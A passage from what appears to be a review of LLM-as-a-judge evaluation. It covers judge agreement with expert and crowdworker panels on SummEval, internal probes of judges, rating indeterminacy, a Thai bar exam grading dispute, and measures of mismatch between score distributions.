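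Feuer and colleagues also compared joint scoring with separate scoring. Separate calls changed the raw scores considerably but did not change the ranking of the chatbots, which they take as evidence that joint scoring didn't cause the problems they found. A stable ranking is weak evidence for this, because a judge could start to distinguish style from correctness on individual answers and still rank the same chatbots first.

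Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three LLM judges score nine sets of human-rated texts, both with a separate call for each criterion and with the whole rubric in one call. Their main runs used separate calls, following advice that goes back to research on halo in human raters. Whole-rubric scoring led to the same conclusions, but they were studying whether cheaper classifiers could replace LLM judges, so their result doesn't settle whether separate calls reduce halo. Separate calls raised the cost by much less than the number of extra requests would suggest.

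### What a judge encodes and what it reports

A judge may also process information about a criterion that its score does not convey. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, looked for such information inside versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with about 27 billion parameters. Both models scored the 1,600 SummEval summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt for each criterion.

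The researchers first computed Krippendorff's alpha between each pair of criteria, treating a rater's scores on two criteria as if they came from two raters. The average over the six pairs was 0.05 for the experts, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen, but 0.45 for crowdworkers. By this measure, the judges separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did, but they differed from the experts in which criteria they scored alike. The alpha between consistency and fluency was 0.43 for the experts and −0.42 for Gemma, while the alpha between coherence and fluency was −0.17 for the experts and 0.53 for Gemma.

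Alpha is a doubtful measure of separation, because it falls when one criterion gets higher scores than another. If a judge gave three summaries 1, 2 and 3 for coherence and 3, 4 and 5 for fluency, the summaries would rank the same on both criteria, yet alpha would be about zero. Some of the apparent separation, among experts as well as judges, may therefore come from differences in the criteria's average scores.

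The judges' fluency scores also had negative agreement with the experts' on 320 test summaries, with an alpha of −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. Over the whole dataset, however, the judges' unrounded scores had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts' (a Kendall's tau of 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen). The judges were mainly too harsh. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5 for fluency, and Gemma gave the same score as the experts on only 13% of summaries and Qwen on 25%. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the judges to look for formatting and capitalisation errors, and the dataset's summaries are all in lower case.

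Haldar and colleagues then recorded each model's internal activity just before it produced a score. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many features, and picked out the few dozen features that were active more often on either the summaries experts rated highly or those they rated poorly. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model, on 1,280 expert-rated summaries to predict the experts' score from these features. They also trained probes on other sets of features and on the full internal activity. The predictions of all the probes agreed positively with the experts' fluency scores, with agreement ranging from 0.42 to 0.60.

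A probe trained on expert scores has an advantage over a judge without access to them, so the researchers also fitted the judge's output to the expert scores, using the same training summaries.

| Fluency: agreement with the experts (alpha) | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | −0.42 | −0.11 |
| Reported score before rounding, remapped without changing its order | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Prediction from the probabilities of all five scores | 0.38 | 0.39 |
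| Probe on selected internal features | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Fitting the five probabilities closes 82% of the gap between the reported score and the probe for Gemma, and 71% for Qwen. Most of the fluency failure was therefore a matter of scale, and the judge's output already contained enough information to correct it. The remaining difference of about 0.2 is evidence that the judge's internal activity held information about fluency that its output did not. For comparison, a single expert's agreement with the median of the other two averaged 0.57.

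On the other three criteria, the probes beat the reported score in five of six cases, although the gains on relevance were small enough to be due to chance. The exception was Gemma on consistency, where the reported score reached 0.64 and the probe 0.56.

The probe shows that the models' internal activity can predict the experts' scores, but not that the models use this information when they score. It therefore doesn't establish that they detect how fluent a summary is and then misreport it. The study didn't test this by changing the internal features and checking whether the score moved. Summaries of the same articles, by the same 16 systems, also appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could have learned to recognise the better systems. The researchers think this can't explain much, partly because a probe that used 13 surface features of the text reached at most 0.14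 on any criterion.

The study's claim that the models represent the four criteria separately is less convincing. Features selected for the same criterion on two halves of the data overlapped by 86% for Gemma and 83% for Qwen, compared with 62% and 40% for features selected for two different criteria. But the researchers selected each criterion's features using the experts' ratings on that criterion. Those ratings differ between criteria, so the selected features would differ even if a model's internal activity were identical under all four prompts.

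A model may therefore be able to assess a criterion even when its scores agree poorly with human ratings. Before rewriting the definition of fluency or replacing the judge, a developer could fit the judge's output to a sample of human scores, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. If agreement stays poor and the model's internal activity can be inspected, a probe can help show whether the information is missing from the model or only from its output.

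## Which people, and which unwritten conventions, set the standard

Two groups of people can read the same instructions, score the same texts and still reward different things, in which case a judge that matches one group can't match the other. In the comparisons so far, the panel's scores were the standard and any gap counted as a fault in the judge.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same summaries

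*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) allows a direct comparison of experts and crowdworkers, because it collected separate scores from each group for 16 systems' summaries of the same 100 news articles. The two groups sometimes differed widely. One of the human-written summaries that came with the articles ended by inviting readers to click for the latest Manchester United news. The experts gave it an average of 2.3 for relevance, and the crowdworkers gave it 4.4.

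In Narayanan's comparison, Qwen2.5-32B, an older open-weight model used as a judge, agreed moderately with the three experts and hardly at all with the five crowdworkers. The table gives its correlations for each criterion, along with two comparisons among the human raters.

| Correlation | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
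|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer who had only the crowdworkers' scores would have rejected this judge, even though the experts' scores might well have justified using it. The experts' average predicts the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge does, so the low correlation with the crowdworkers isn't due to a weak judge. Larger models didn't help either. Across six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with a dip along the way, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

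The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so they weren't scoring at random either. Their average scores had a reliability of 0.82 to 0.83, depending on the criterion, compared with 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts. Correcting for noise in the human scores would therefore have given no reason to reject either panel. Narayanan ruled out two simple explanations. The crowdworkers weren't just rewarding length, which correlated with their scores at 0.09 or less. Nor were they applying the experts' overall impression to every criterion, since the two panels' overall scores correlated at only 0.07.

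Narayanan's conclusion that the judge faithfully reproduces what the experts measure is too strong. A single expert's scores correlated with the other two experts' at 0.76 on average, while the judge's correlated with the panel's at 0.55. The judge did about as well as an expert only on relevance.

The panels also followed different procedures. Both had the same instructions, but the experts scored in two rounds and could see one another's first scores during the second. The crowdworkers scored once, without seeing anyone else's scores. According to figures that Narayanan quotes from the original study, after the first round the experts agreed with one another less than the crowdworkers did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.49), but after the second they agreed more (0.71).

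Researchers usually discard the crowdworkers' scores. *HaRiM+* (2022) defends this partly because the experts received further instruction after the first round and then agreed better. But seeing each other's scores would make the experts agree more even if none of their scores became more accurate. Expertise, extra instruction and the second round could each have contributed to the gap between the experts and the crowdworkers, and these data can't separate their effects.

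### How much of the variance comes from the systems

SummEval exists to compare summarisation systems, so a panel's scores should differ between systems. Narayanan checks this with the share of variance that the systems explain:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $\bar y_g$ is the average score of system $g$'s summaries, $n_g$ is their number, and $\bar y$ is the average of all the scores. Suppose one system's two summaries get a 4 and a 5, and another's get a 1 and a 2. The share of the variance explained by system is then 90%. If the first system's summaries get a 1 and a 5 instead, and the second's get a 2 and a 4, both systems average 3 and the share is zero, although the four scores are the same. Grouping the summaries by source article instead of by system gives a second share.

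| Share of variance explained | By system | By article |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.01 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Expected by chance | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The crowdworkers' scores contain no detectable information about which system is better. If the systems' average scores differ only by chance, their rankings will also be due to chance. This fits a result in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), where individual experts ranked the systems on relevance much more consistently than individual crowdworkers did.

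Differences between articles account for about 5 to 10% of the variance in the crowdworkers' average scores, after allowing for the 6% that chance alone produces with 100 articles. Narayanan therefore overstates their role in describing the scores as varying mainly by article. About 83% of the variance in the averages is reliable, so most of what the crowdworkers agreed on was specific to individual summaries. The study doesn't identify what it was.

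A data error could also produce this pattern. If each set of crowdworker scores had been attached to the wrong summary of the right article, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and their scores would still differ between articles, but the differences between systems would disappear, along with most of any correlation with the experts. Nobody has reported such an error. But Narayanan checked his copy of the data by reproducing published alpha values, which could not have revealed this error because alpha doesn't depend on which summary a set of scores belongs to.

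The variance share can show that a panel is unsuitable for ranking systems, but not that it is suitable. The 16 systems explained 34% of the variance in the logarithm of summary length, more than the 27% they explained on average in the experts' scores, so a rater who only counted words would pass. Likewise, the judge's higher share doesn't make it a better rater than the experts. The diagnostic also assumes that the systems differ in quality. If they were equally good, even a perfect panel's share would be at chance level. And a panel that can't rank systems might still be useful for another purpose, such as choosing the best summary of each article.

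These results come from a single dataset, SummEval. Narayanan looked at 13 resources for validating judges, and only SummEval had two identifiable panels, enough ratings per text and several systems to compare. He does cite a precedent in machine translation, where Freitag and colleagues found in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently, and that automatic metrics could follow the professionals more closely.

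### Conventions missing from the rubric

Two panels of raters with the same written instructions can give different scores because they know different things beyond those instructions. Trained raters discuss examples, learn what is normal for the people they assess, and settle doubtful cases in the same way. An LLM judge that receives only the rubric lacks this shared background.

Rao and Callison-Burch looked for such conventions in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, their comparison of LLM judges with cheaper classifiers. The LLM judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the main classifier was Jev. On all seven sets of texts with graded scales, the four models agreed with one another more than with the human scores. On six of the seven, all four gave lower scores on average than people did.

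The size of the gap varied with the wording of the criteria. In one set, two trained raters scored essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. The cohesion levels are described partly by things a reader can point to, such as transitional words, while the grammar levels differ only in whether errors occur "throughout" or are "many", "some", "minimal" or "few or no".

| Learner essays, scale of 1 to 5 | Cohesion | Grammar |
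|---|---|---|
| Judges' exact agreement with the human score | 36–45% | 0–19% |
| One rater's exact agreement with the other | 45% | 50% |
| Judges' average difference from the human score | −0.5 to −0.6 | −1.0 to −2.0 |

Whether a learner's errors count as "many" depends on how many errors similar learners usually make. Both human raters gave one essay a 2 for grammar, while every LLM judge gave it a 1. Gemini justified its score by noting errors in virtually every clause, which is a fair reading of "throughout" for a rater that has never seen the other essays.

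A similar contrast appeared in ratings of chatbot answers. The judges' weighted kappa with the human scores was 0.58 to 0.69 for verbosity, which anyone can see on the page, and at most 0.33 for the other three criteria. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because human scores for correctness, one of the three, correlated at 0.94 with overall helpfulness, so the raters may not have been scoring correctness alone.

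Raters may also judge a text relative to others in the same collection. Two dialogue collections used the same wording and three-level scale to rate how interesting a reply is. In the first, people gave the top level 59% of the time, and the judges' scores were 0.7 to 1.0 levels below people's. In the second, people gave it 35% of the time, and the judges' scores were at most 0.3 levels below. No single correction for the judges' severity would have worked for both collections. Adding one level to every judge score raised exact agreement with people from at most 27% to at least 70% in the first, but lowered it in the second.

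Other conventions look more like habits. One criterion asked whether a reply made good use of a given fact, but some conversations had no fact to use. The raters passed all 18 replies in those conversations. Each LLM judge failed 12 or 13 of them, and Jev failed 16. The raters evidently had a rule for the missing fact that the judges' instructions didn't include.

Missing conventions are one possible explanation. The judges may instead share habits from similar training data, interpret rubrics too literally, or avoid the highest scores. A judge that avoids the top score would differ most from raters who often give it, which matches the pattern in the two dialogue collections. Where the human raters disagreed with one another, the label may be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that they can't distinguish these causes with their data, and that they identified the conventions by looking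 at the judges' errors.

Some of the gap on the learner essays came from the study's choices. The criterion described level 5 as "native-like facility", which may have made the judges stricter. Nearly half the human averages fell halfway between two levels, and the study rounded them up. For Jev, this rounding accounts for 0.23 levels of an average gap of well over one level.

The second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, is the strongest evidence that missing conventions don't fully explain the disagreement. It received the same wording with no example essays, yet one version matched the human score 51.0% of the time, while the two human raters matched each other 51.4% of the time. Its disclosed training sources don't include these essays. Either it learned a suitable idea of learner writing from other data, or the written levels were enough and the other judges misapplied them. The Decider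 departed from the human scores in the same direction as the LLM judges on only four of the seven suspected conventions.

### When more than one rating is right

A rubric can also leave a careful rater with two acceptable answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most studies use forced choice, where each rater must pick one answer. Raters can instead give a response set, which contains every answer they consider reasonable.

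Suppose people and two LLM judges label 100 comments as toxic or harmless. Everyone agrees that 20 are toxic and 50 are harmless. For the other 30, people think either label is reasonable but choose "harmless" if they have to pick one. Judge J also marks both labels as reasonable but picks "toxic" when it has to choose. Judge K marks only "harmless" as reasonable.

| | People | Judge J | Judge K |
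|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable labels for the 30 borderline comments | either | either | harmless |
| Label when forced to choose | harmless | toxic | harmless |
| Agreement with people, forced choice | | 70% | 100% |
| Agreement with people, response sets | | 100% | 70% |
| Comments that could reasonably be called toxic | 50 | 50 | 20 |

We would pick Judge K if we used forced-choice ratings. But if a website wants a moderator to check every comment that people could reasonably call toxic, Judge K will miss 30 of the 50, while Judge J will find them all. Judge K is the right choice if the website only wants to remove comments that people would call toxic when they must choose. Response sets contain information that forced choice discards, but whether they are the better standard depends on what the website wants.

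Forced-choice labels alone can't recover that information. Let $p$ be the share of people who choose "toxic" for a comment, and let $\beta^H$ be the probability that someone who chose "harmless" would also have accepted "toxic". The share of people who consider "toxic" reasonable is then

$$p+\beta^H(1-p)$$

If 20% of raters choose "toxic" in a forced choice, the share who consider the comment reasonably toxic is 20% when $\beta^H$ is 0, 44% when it is 0.3 and 60% when it is 0.5. A website that acts when this share is at least half would therefore act on the comment only in the last case.

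In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine LLMs, judges selected through validation with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), estimates the judges' own $\beta$ for the fluency of summaries at between 0.1 and 0.53, so models evidently differ a great deal in how they settle doubtful cases.

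The evidence about people in these experiments is weaker. The datasets contained only forced-choice labels, so the researchers assumed a range of values for $\beta^H$ and used those values to construct people's response sets. The results show how much harm forced choice could do if people often consider several answers reasonable, but not how often they do. The experiments also use a single $\beta^H$ for each task, although some texts are surely more ambiguous than others.

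The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and define when to use it. Where this isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets, in which raters select every reasonable answer, or at least collecting both a single answer and a response set for a small subset of texts. In their simulations, 100 texts with both were nearly as good as complete response sets. Response sets take raters more effort and require a fixed list of options, so the method works on a 1-to-5 scale but not directly on a continuous score.

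### Three examiners and one missing citation

The Thai bar examination provides a real example of a rule that can be read two ways. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 LLMs graded the same 15 answers from 0 to 10. Every grader had the question, a model answer and the official grading regulation.

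Under the regulation, the grade depends on both the conclusion and the reasoning. A correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 with "unusable" reasoning and 7 to 8 with "good" reasoning, with grades in between. In three answers to a question about company directors, the candidates reached the right conclusion but didn't cite section 1023/1, the exception that the model answer treats as decisive. The regulation doesn't cover this omission.

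| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second answer | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third answer | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The examiners agreed that the conclusions were right and that the citation was missing. The omission decided the grade for Examiner A, while Examiners B and C gave credit for an argument that covered the substance of the exception without naming it. General severity doesn't explain the difference, because Examiner A averaged only 0.6 to 0.8 points below the other two on the other 12 answers, and the gap on these three was more than 5 points.

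These three answers account for most of the difference in consistency between the examiners and the LLMs. Over all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three LLMs in the table. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the LLMs.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that 22 of the 26 LLMs agreed with Examiners B and C, three fell in between, and none reproduced Examiner A's reading. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, giving two of the answers a 1 or less but the other a 5.5. The count of 22 is generous, because it includes any LLM that averaged at least 5 on the three answers. Only 16 averaged within the 6 to 8 range that Examiners B and C gave. On the first answer, all three LLMs in the table rated the reasoning "acceptable", which differs from both Examiner A's reading and the one Examiners B and C shared.

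According to the study, choosing a judge for its agreement with the panel will favour the majority's reading. That is a fair concern about how benchmarks choose judges, but it can't explain why these LLMs' scores didn't match Examiner A's reading, since nobody had selected the LLMs for agreement. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from three answers to one question, and Examiner A is the only person known to hold the minority view. A larger panel might have split evenly or left Examiner A as the only dissenter. Averaging the examiners' scores doesn't solve the problem, because the average for these answers is about 5, and no examiner gave any of them a score between 2 and 6.

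### Deciding whose error it is

Since $\gamma$ only compares a judge with a panel, deciding which of them is wrong requires something outside the two sets of scores.

If the aim is to predict a particular panel's scores, any difference between the judge's scores and the panel's is the judge's error. For example, a testing company that replaces trained raters with LLM judges needs scores on the raters' scale. The judges' low grammar scores are wrong for that purpose, even if they fit the written levels well.

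If the aim is to measure a quality such as accuracy, the human panel is only one source of evidence and can be wrong. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, two of three crowdworkers rated an answer "entirely accurate" even though it said that an SD card needs no power supply. All the judges rated it "partially accurate", and Gemini identified the false claim. The facts and the rubric both support the judges here, so counting the disagreement as judge error would give a higher score to a judge that missed the mistake.

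Agreement among the judges isn't a good enough reason to trust them either. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how three LLM judges had scored the items behind Jev's 84 most confident errors. The LLM judges had given the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels, but the judges' answers clearly aren't independent of one another.

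In the Thai case, neither side is mistaken about the facts, and more grading won't reveal which reading is correct. The Bar Council could settle the question by amending the regulation. Until then, a benchmark could report an LLM judge's agreement with each reading separately.

But a legitimate reading should follow from the rule and apply consistently to other answers, and not every odd pattern of scores meets that test. GPT-5.4 Mini scored the three disputed answers 7.5 to 8, apparently in line with Examiners B and C. However, its explanations repeatedly described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, yet it gave high grades for the correct conclusion. Over all 15 answers, its scores correlated at −0.21 with Examiner B's. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores fell between the two readings only because it gave every answer either a 3.5 or a 7.5.

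Rao and Callison-Burch suggest testing for the suspected conventions by giving the judges' exact instructions to untrained people, which nobody has yet done with these data. If those people also scored the learner essays a level too low, the instructions would probably be missing something the trained raters knew. If they scored like the trained raters, the fault would more likely lie with the judges.

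## Overall score distributions unlike human ones

Whichever human raters set the standard, an LLM judge grading the same texts often gives a different proportion of 5s, 4s and so on. This is easy to check by comparing the pooled distributions, or histograms of all the scores, because nobody has to match the judge's scores with the human ones text by text. However, these distributions don't show which text got which score.

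### Common shapes

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, early 2025) lists how often six models and the three experts gave each score to the SummEval summaries. The models are old, but their scores show most of the common distribution shapes. Mistral 7B's relevance scores were bunched at the top, with 95% at 5, compared with 22% of the experts' scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro's fluency scores were bunched in the middle, with 77% at 3. Four of the six models almost never gave a 5 for coherence, while the experts did so a quarter of the time.

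LLM judges can also give certain scores more often than neighbouring ones for no reason in the text. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), which had models score texts on several scales, found that scores clustered on whole numbers and at the midpoint of the scale. People favour round numbers too, so this is a mismatch only if the human scores don't cluster in the same places.

*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measured models' favourite scores directly by asking five models for random scores with nothing to grade. Llama and Prometheus leaned towards the highest scores, Gemma towards both ends, and Qwen and Mistral towards 1. These preferences changed with the range of the scale and when the prompt described the grading task, so a developer can't measure them once and apply the same correction everywhere. Correcting for them worked better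 when the researchers had measured them with the task description in the prompt, which is some evidence that favourite scores affect real grades.

### Four ways to measure the difference

Let $p_k$ be the share of human scores at level $k$ and $q_k$ the judge's share. Let $P_k$ and $Q_k$ be the shares at level $k$ or lower. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

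$$\text{TV}=\frac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k|$$

It is the smallest share of scores that would have to change for the two histograms to match. The Jensen–Shannon divergence instead compares each histogram with the average of the two, $m_k=(p_k+q_k)/2$:

$$\text{JS}=\frac12\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\frac12\sum_k q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1. Some studies use the related Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two histograms directly, but it becomes infinite if the judge never gives a score that people sometimes give. This is a serious drawback because judges often leave some scores unused.

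The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative shares, and the Wasserstein distance is the sum of those gaps, as in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026):

$$\text{KS}=\max_k|P_k-Q_k|,\qquad W=\sum_k|P_k-Q_k|$$

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) describes the Wasserstein distance as the effort of turning one histogram into another, calculated as the share of the histogram moved times how far it moves. On a rating scale, the distance is measured in points. It is at least the difference between the two average scores, and it equals that difference if all the movement is in one direction.

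Suppose a panel gives every text a 5, one judge gives every text a 4, and another gives every text a 1. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon ignore the order of the scores, so both are 1 for each judge. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic depends on the order but not on how many levels separate the scores, so it is also 1 for each judge. Only the Wasserstein distance differs between the judges, at 1 point for the first and 4 for the second. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) therefore uses it where the possible answers have an order, and a Kullback–Leibler divergence where they don't.

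### Fluency scores on SummEval

The table gives the shares for fluency from Calderon and colleagues' study. The last row shows the same Gemini 1.5 Flash model with four scored examples in its prompt.

| Fluency score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0% | 2% | 8% | 2% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 16% | 77% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 18% | 54% | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, four examples | 0% | 1% | 7% | 24% | 68% |

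Gemini 1.5 Pro's shares of scores 1 to 5 differ from the experts' by 0, 0.14, 0.69, 0.05 and 0.88. The total variation distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.88. The experts' cumulative shares up to scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.12, and Gemini's are 0, 0.16, 0.93 and 1. The gaps between them are 0, 0.14, 0.83 and 0.88. The largest gap, 0.88, is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and the sum of the gaps, 1.85 points, is the Wasserstein distance.

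| Distance from the experts | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.85 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 1.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, four examples | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Four examples removed most of the difference for Flash, though this may not have required much understanding of fluency. Calderon and colleagues picked the examples at random, and if 88% of fluency labels are 5s, all four examples will have a 5 about 60% of the time. A model could get close to the experts' histogram just by following the examples and giving nearly everything a 5.

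Flash's correlation with the experts also rose, from 0.47 to 0.60, but both figures pool all four criteria. The experts' average scores were similar for fluency (4.76) and consistency (4.67) and much lower for the other two criteria. Without examples, Flash averaged 3.11 for fluency and 4.08 for consistency. With examples, it averaged 4.59 and 4.66. Learning the usual score for each criterion would raise the pooled correlation even if Flash got no better at telling fluent summaries from clumsy ones.

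### How large a distance is large?

Two groups of people wouldn't produce identical histograms either, so a distance of 0 from the human scores is too strict a target for a judge. A distance of 0.23 points needs to be compared with the distance between two groups of people. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), in which people and models rated how likely a statement was, had new participants rate 30 of the items and used the distance between the two human groups as the baseline for the models.

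*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested judges for an AI dental hygiene coach without human scores, using the distance between two established judges as its reference. This method can identify a judge that scores differently from the others, but all of the judges' scores could be equally far from human ones.

Small samples make all of these distances larger, because chance differences between histograms add up instead of cancelling out. Two raters might each give all five scores equally often in the long run. If each grades a separate random sample of 50 texts, their histograms will differ on average by about 0.28 points in Wasserstein distance and 0.16 in total variation. With 5,000 texts each, the averages fall to 0.03 and 0.02.

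Calderon and colleagues ran the prompts with examples on at most 300 items per dataset, which may mean only about 75 for fluency. With so few items, chance alone would put Flash about 0.07 points from the experts, so the remaining distance of 0.23 is probably real, though it could be noticeably smaller or larger in a new sample.

If the judge and a person have graded the same texts, chance matters less, because both histograms reflect the same mix of good and bad work. A simple test is to swap the two scores on about half the texts, chosen at random, recompute the distance between the histograms, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the judge and the person use the scale alike, the real distance should be typical of the distances after swapping. The test requires one person's scores, because averaging several people's scores narrows the human histogram and adds fractional scores. A judge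 could match the histogram of averages only by avoiding extreme scores more than the individual raters do.

### Bunched human scores

When nearly all the human scores are the same, correlation and kappa fall even if the judge makes no more mistakes. Suppose a judge gives each score as often as the experts do on SummEval, but is two points off on one summary in eight and agrees with them on the rest. The table compares this judge on coherence, where the experts used the whole scale, and on fluency, where they mostly gave 5s.

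| | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the experts' scores | 1.33 | 0.46 |
| Exact agreement | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Pearson $r$ and quadratically weighted $\kappa$ | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Cohen's $\kappa$ | 0.83 | 0.43 |

If two sets of scores have the same average and the same variance $s^2$, and the average squared difference between them is $D$, then

$$r=\kappa_w=1-\frac{D}{2s^2}$$

Here $D$ is 0.5 for both criteria, so the smaller variance on fluency accounts for the whole drop. Cohen's kappa falls because chance agreement is higher on fluency.

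A judge can have high exact agreement with human raters without distinguishing good responses from bad ones. Haldar and colleagues point out that a judge that gave every summary a 5 for fluency would match the median expert score 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0. By contrast, *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to score behaviour that reflects personality traits. GPT-5.4 matched the median of four human raters on only 64% of 200 responses, but 98.5% of its scores were within a point of the median and its weighted kappa was 0.905.

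Bunched scores can also make error measures misleadingly low. Yang and colleagues measured the gap between models' descriptions of their own personality and their behaviour. The small model Qwen3-1.7B had an average squared gap of 0.189, compared with 0.445 for people, mainly because both sets of its scores were close to the midpoint.

A low correlation on bunched ratings may therefore mean either that the judge is poor or that the texts in the sample differ little in quality. Adding more weak texts would help show which, but the resulting statistics would describe the enriched sample. Correlation and kappa would probably both be lower on the texts that the judge normally grades.

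### Newer judges

Studies from 2026 still find score distributions unlike human ones, though the shape depends on the model, the task and the prompt. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models review 1,000 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. With the more detailed of two prompts, DeepSeek-V3 gave 59% of the papers 8 out of 10 and 15% of them 2 out of 10. Adding its ratings to the human reviewers' ratings lowered Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, from 0.34 to 0.14 on the ICLR papers, averaged over five years. Adding GPT-5's ratings instead raised it slightly, to 0.36.

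Żurawicki and colleagues blame DeepSeek's result on its being a "near-constant reviewer", but it gave so many 8s and 2s that its ratings must have a standard deviation of at least 2 points. The problem must largely be which papers it rated high and which it rated low.

The description fits the reviewers' confidence scores much better. Reviewers also state how confident they are in their review, from 1 to 5.

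| Confidence score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1% | 8% | 33% | 46% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 61% | 35% |

DeepSeek's average score is only 0.38 points above the human average, but the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.62. The difference in averages understates the mismatch because DeepSeek gave neither the low scores nor the 5s that people gave. A more concise prompt also changed the models' distributions, raising GPT-5's share of 3s to 27% and Qwen's share of 5s to 77%.

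*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found an even flatter pattern in two somewhat older models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large. Human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear acceptances. Given only the text, both models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. General leniency can't explain this, because the models scored clear rejections at least 3.6 points higher than people did, but clear acceptances at most 0.4 points higher.

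Model scores can also bunch in the middle of the scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, models placed 44% to 67% of texts in the middle category for political leaning, depending on the scale, compared with 19% in the human labels. Their sentiment scores were much closer to the human pattern, and they used the middle category slightly less often than people did.

Score distributions can differ in these ways even when their averages are similar. In Haldar and colleagues' data, the experts and Gemma 3 had similar average scores for relevance, but the experts' most common score was 4 and Gemma's was 5.

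A judge with a narrow score distribution can still match a human rater better than judges with wider ones. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, GPT-5.4 had the most tightly grouped scores of the five judges and the smallest average error relative to the human expert, 10.2 percentage points. Grok 4.3 had the widest spread and the largest error, 13.0 points, although its average score was only 2 points above the expert's. The study's plot of the judges' scores marks the expert's average but not the expert's spread, so readers can't tell from it which of these two judges had the more human-like distribution.

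### Matching histograms, different scores

A judge can match the human score distribution exactly and still give nearly every text the wrong score, as the earlier example of a panel's scores in reverse order showed. Calderon and colleagues' results for consistency, the criterion about factual accuracy, come close to this in practice.

| Consistency | Wasserstein distance from the experts | Correlation with the experts |
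|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 0.53 |
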